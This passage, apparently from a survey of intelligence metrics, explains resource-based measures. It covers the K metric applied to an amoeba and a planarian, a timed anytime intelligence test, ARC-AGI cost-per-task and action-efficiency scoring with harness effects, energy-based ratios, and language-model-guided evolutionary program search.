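Here τ_blind is the average cost at which a random walk reaches a goal state, and τ_agent is the organism's average cost. K expresses savings over blind search in powers of ten instead of bits. An organism that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional unit of K means a cost ten times lower.

The first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which crawls toward higher concentrations of a signaling chemical:

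1. The cell has to travel 100 micrometers, about ten times its own length, to reach food.
2. Without a signal, it wanders. Experiments that tracked single cells give a diffusion coefficient D of 30 to 40 square micrometers per minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time for a random walk over a distance L as L²/D, which is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds.
3. A cell that follows the signal arrives in about 100 seconds.
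4. It is therefore 150 to 200 times faster than the random walk, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common formula, L²/2D, would lower K only to between 1.88 and 2.00. The cell's speed and its distance from the food matter more. Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that the cell extends itself by about 3 micrometers every 15 seconds. At that speed the trip would take 500 seconds, and K would be about 1.5. K rises with distance because the random walk's time grows with the square of the distance, while the directed cell's time grows only in proportion to it. The same amoeba has a K of about 1.2 if the food is one cell length away and about 3.2 if it is a hundred cell lengths away.

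A bigger problem is that L²/D is roughly the time a cell takes to wander 100 micrometers in any direction, which is much easier than finding a particular patch of food. On an unlimited flat surface, the average time to find the patch is infinite. In a round dish of radius R, with a patch of radius a at the center and a cell that starts at distance r from the center, it is

$$\tau_{\text{blind}} = \frac{R^2}{2D}\ln\frac{r}{a} - \frac{r^2-a^2}{4D}$$

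If the dish has a radius of 1 millimeter, the patch a radius of 10 micrometers, and the cell starts 100 micrometers from the center, the random walk takes about two million seconds and K rises to 4.3. In a dish ten times as wide, K is 6.3, although the amoeba that follows the signal behaves the same way in both dishes.

The second example is the planarian *Dugesia japonica*, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium chloride in the water destroys the heads of about 83% of these worms within 72 hours. By day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate the chemical. Planarians don't normally meet this chemical in nature, so Chis-Ciure and Levin treat the recovery as a search for the right genes to adjust:

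1. In the new heads, 1.98% of the 138,026 known gene transcripts, or about 2,700, had changed their level of activity.
2. Suppose that tolerance requires a change in exactly ten of these. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten from 2,700.
3. The worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells. If each one tries a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all takes 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ years.
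4. The worm needed 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds. It was about 2 × 10²¹ times faster, so K is about 21.

Nobody knows how many genes have to change. Repeating the calculation with other numbers gives very different results:

| Genes that must change | K |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 44 |

If only one or two genes matter, the worm does no better than random search. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative, and it is conservative about the number of candidate genes, since choosing ten from all 138,026 transcripts instead of 2,700 would raise K from 21 to 38. But the calculation assumes that only one combination works. If a billion combinations would work, K would fall to 12.

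The random search also makes no use of partial success. If each correct change made the tissue slightly healthier, a search could test genes one at a time, as with the lock that shows how many bits are correct. The 100,000 stem cells could then test all 2,700 genes in a single 30-hour round. The worm would still have a K of 21, although it took far longer than this simple method would. The worm also used some of the 37 days to grow the head. It may have inherited a general response to damaged ion channels, in which case part of the search happened during evolution.

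Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is "only as good as the null model", the random search used for comparison, and see an advantage in making researchers state their assumptions. They also note that K adds across the stages of a search if the stages' cost ratios multiply. The ratios don't multiply for trips made one after the other. If an amoeba has to visit two patches in turn instead of one, it and the random walk both take twice as long, so K stays the same.

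Both examples measure only time. They leave out the work evolution did beforehand and the organism's energy use, although the formula allows for energy. K compares the resources an organism uses with those that one particular method, blind search, would use. It doesn't measure difficulty, which would require comparison with the best available method.

### An intelligence test with a clock

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, start from the Legg-Hutter measure. They object that it ignores physical time, so slow agents and exhaustive search can score as well as quicker methods. Their *anytime test* is meant for animals, people and machines of any speed and ability. The examiner can stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which is more accurate the longer the test runs.

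As in the Legg-Hutter measure, the agent acts in many environments and collects rewards. The environments respond immediately. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random averages zero. In one example, a robot sees three cells, each with a button. One cell contains a white ball and another contains a black ball. The robot gains 1 if it presses the button under the white ball and loses 1 if it presses the button under the black ball. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2 over the arrangements in the example, and one that always presses the button under the white ball averages 1.

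Each environment runs for a fixed time τ. To keep hyperactive agents from winning by speed alone, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use the average reward per action. This creates a different loophole. An agent could act at random until it was ahead and then stop. To close it, they leave out the most recent rewards of an agent that has stopped acting:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n^*}\sum_{k=1}^{n^*} r_k, \qquad n^* = \left\lfloor n\,\frac{t}{\tau}\right\rfloor$$

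Here n is the number of actions, t is the time of the last one, and r_k is the reward for action k. The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose an environment runs for 60 seconds and an agent takes 20 actions in the first 30 seconds, then stops after a lucky run. Only its first ten rewards count, so the lucky run doesn't help. If it stopped much earlier, its score would fall to zero.

The examiner doesn't know in advance how fast or intelligent an agent is, so the test starts with very simple environments and very short times, then increases the complexity and the time as it adapts to the agent's level. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also define versions that leave out time, because psychologists disagree about whether speed is part of intelligence. Some people seem unable to solve many difficult problems, however long they have.

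*Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (Insa-Cabrera et al., 2011) reports an early trial that gave a simplified version of the test to a small group of people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. The two scored about the same, which was disappointing because people can do far more than Q-learning. So the environments probably missed much of what makes people intelligent.

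In the timed version of the test, a slow agent scores lower because it has less opportunity to learn and act. The test limits time in seconds but doesn't count energy, memory or the number of processors, so faster hardware can raise the score. The test also accounts for an environment's complexity, including how long the environment takes to compute. Complexity is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a complex environment can have a simple winning strategy.

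### Dollars per task

In Chollet's ARC puzzles, a solver sees a few examples of how colored grids change and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmarks, publishes what AI systems cost to test. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored higher when it used more computation. With six sampled answers per task, o3 scored 75.7% on 100 tasks at a retail cost of $2,680, or about $27 per task. With 1,024 samples per task, it used 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%.

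ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task instead of combining them into one number. It draws a line through each model's results at different levels of reasoning, so readers can see part of each system's achievement curve and decide for themselves how much a few extra points are worth.

A dollar figure covers everything the AI company charges for, including computation, but it doesn't separately include the cost of training the model. It also depends on market prices, so a discount can make a model look more efficient even though the model hasn't changed.

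Cost per task measures how much money a system spends. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Case and Danger later reported a score of 13.33% at $0.000035 per task in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program uses no neural network and takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. The comparison isn't exact, because the program solved public tasks and the contest used private ones. But it suggests that much of what earlier systems spent was unnecessary for a score at that level. The cost of the cheapest known system is only an upper limit on the difficulty of the tasks.

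Scores have since risen sharply. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The winning entry in the 2026 contest reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

### Actions per level

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people take when they play the game for the first time:

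1. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If their number is even, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values.
2. An AI that completes the level in a actions scores (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15. An AI that doesn't complete it scores nothing.
3. The score for a game is a weighted average of its levels. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An AI that misses a level can't make up for it by playing the others faster.
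4. The total is the average over all games, from 0% to 100%.

Suppose a game has three levels. An AI matches the human baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second, and fails the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is

$$\frac{1\times 1 + 2\times 0.25 + 3\times 0}{1+2+3} = 0.25$$

Even with perfect efficiency on the first two levels, it could not have scored more than 3/6, or 50%.

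Division doesn't reward quick, worthless attempts here, because only agents that complete the level get a score. Squaring penalizes waste severely, since an AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets only 1% for the level. An AI reaches the maximum of 1.15 with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and further savings don't raise its score.

The baseline was originally the second-best human player's action count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rule gave luck too much influence. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice could make the shortest solution impossible. The change to the median makes the test easier. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 20, an AI that takes 20 now scores 100% on the level instead of 25%.

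At the launch, the best AI systems scored below 1%. By July 24, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the record with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

These scores depend strongly on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to this difference in July. The table combines ARC Prize's results with the Standard-harness scores Faisal reports for the three newer models.

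| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both kinds of resource use in the most detail. With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used actions more efficiently than a typical person. It took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved.

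Measured in dollars, Astra is much less efficient than the human testers. Its best run in that report scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Most of that was for their time. Electricity equal to the energy a brain uses during a game would cost about 0.067 cents.

A higher reasoning setting didn't always cost more. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting and 38.6% for $48,090 at the medium one. Thinking longer before each action may have helped it avoid many useless moves, which also cost money. Preserving earlier reasoning also reduced the number of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. On the cases that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs, which preserved earlier reasoning, used 49% fewer tokens.

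An action count leaves out all this reasoning. Another harness let Astra run its own code, and it wrote models of the games and programs that searched those models for good moves. The official rules count only the moves the AI makes in the real game, not the moves these programs test.

The score therefore measures how much experience a system uses. The human baseline is a rough estimate of a level's difficulty, since longer levels take more actions. But it reflects how many actions a typical person needs, not the fewest possible. On the levels where Astra beat the baseline, the minimum is clearly lower than what the median person needs.

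### Energy

Energy can serve as a common unit for brains and computers. Elija Perrier's *Watts-Per-Intelligence* divides the power a system uses by its score on a finite list of weighted tasks:

$$\Phi = \frac{P}{I} = \frac{E}{\tau\,I}$$

P is the power in watts, I is the weighted task score, and E is the energy the system uses during a time τ. A lower Φ is better. Perrier derives a lower bound from *Landauer's principle*, the physical law that erasing one bit releases at least a certain amount of heat:

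1. Erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least c = k_B T ln 2 joules, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. Suppose an algorithm has to perform at least N irreversible operations, such as erasures. Real hardware uses F times the minimum energy, so E = FNc.
3. Assume that each irreversible operation can add at most α to the task score, so I is at most αN.
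4. Dividing the power by the score gives

$$\Phi \ge \frac{c\,F}{\alpha\,\tau}$$

For a given τ, engineers can lower this bound either by building hardware with less overhead, which lowers F, or by finding algorithms that get more out of each operation, which raises α. The overhead factor F is close to the ratio of expenditure to difficulty only in a narrow sense, because N is the minimum for one particular algorithm, and a different algorithm might do the same tasks with far fewer operations.

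The argument depends mostly on the third step, in which Perrier assumes a limit on intelligence per irreversible operation because planning involves discarding alternatives. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally this holds. The article compares ordinary processors, graphics processors and brain-like chips using assumed overheads, and gives no measured value of α or Φ for any system.

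Dividing by power also creates an incentive to run slowly. Suppose two systems complete the same tasks with 1,000 joules each. One takes 10 seconds at 100 watts, and the other takes 100 seconds at 10 watts. The slower system's Φ is ten times better, but measuring joules per unit of achievement would score them equally.

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar ratio for language models, dividing accuracy by power drawn for more than 20 models small enough to run on personal devices. Better models and better chips both contributed to a 5.3-fold rise in accuracy per watt between 2023 and 2025. Like other ratios, this one could give the top score to a program that merely guesses, so it is useful mainly for choosing among models that are accurate enough for the job.

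These ratios charge for the power a system uses while it runs. They leave out the energy that went into training it and manufacturing its chips, and they measure expenditure. Energy can also enter a definition of difficulty. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, modifies Levin complexity by replacing the running time with the energy E that a program needs:

$$H_e(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 E(p) \;:\; \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

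Özkural also uses an estimate that the universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Even with that many operations, universal search could be sure of finding a pattern only if the pattern's shortest description was less than about 400 bits, and finding anything more complex would require luck or earlier knowledge.

### Fewer evaluations through better proposals

Earlier knowledge can greatly reduce the number of candidates a search has to test. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) search for programs with the help of a language model. Their basic procedure resembles an evolution strategy:

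1. A researcher supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores any candidate.
2. The system picks some of the best programs so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The model proposes a change, which it can base on what it knows about mathematics and programming.
4. The system runs the new program, records its score and returns to step 2.

A random mutation usually breaks a program, whereas a language model's changes usually make sense. Better models seem to need fewer attempts. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025), FunSearch used millions of language-model samples, while thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice.

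Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) reduced the number of evaluations further with *ShinkaEvolve*. One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had already improved on the best known arrangement, and ShinkaEvolve found one slightly better than AlphaEvolve's after only 150 samples. It saves evaluations partly by not running proposed programs that are too similar to earlier ones. It also learns during the search which of several language models gives the most useful proposals.

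The three figures don't come from a controlled comparison, since the systems differ in many ways and mostly worked on different problems. Good proposals can also come from systems without a language model. Case and Danger's program for the ARC puzzles guides its evolutionary search with handwritten rules that recognize common patterns.

An evaluation count includes only the trials. It leaves out the computation behind each proposal, the training of the language model, and the researcher's choice of a starting program. The 150 samples give an upper limit on the difficulty of the circle problem, but only for methods that can use similar language models.

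Whether it is worth using a language model to reduce the number of trials depends on how long each trial takes. If a trial takes an hour on a large computer, reducing a million trials to 150 saves more than a century of computing. If a trial takes a microsecond, a million random trials take one second, which is less time than a language model needs to write its first proposal.
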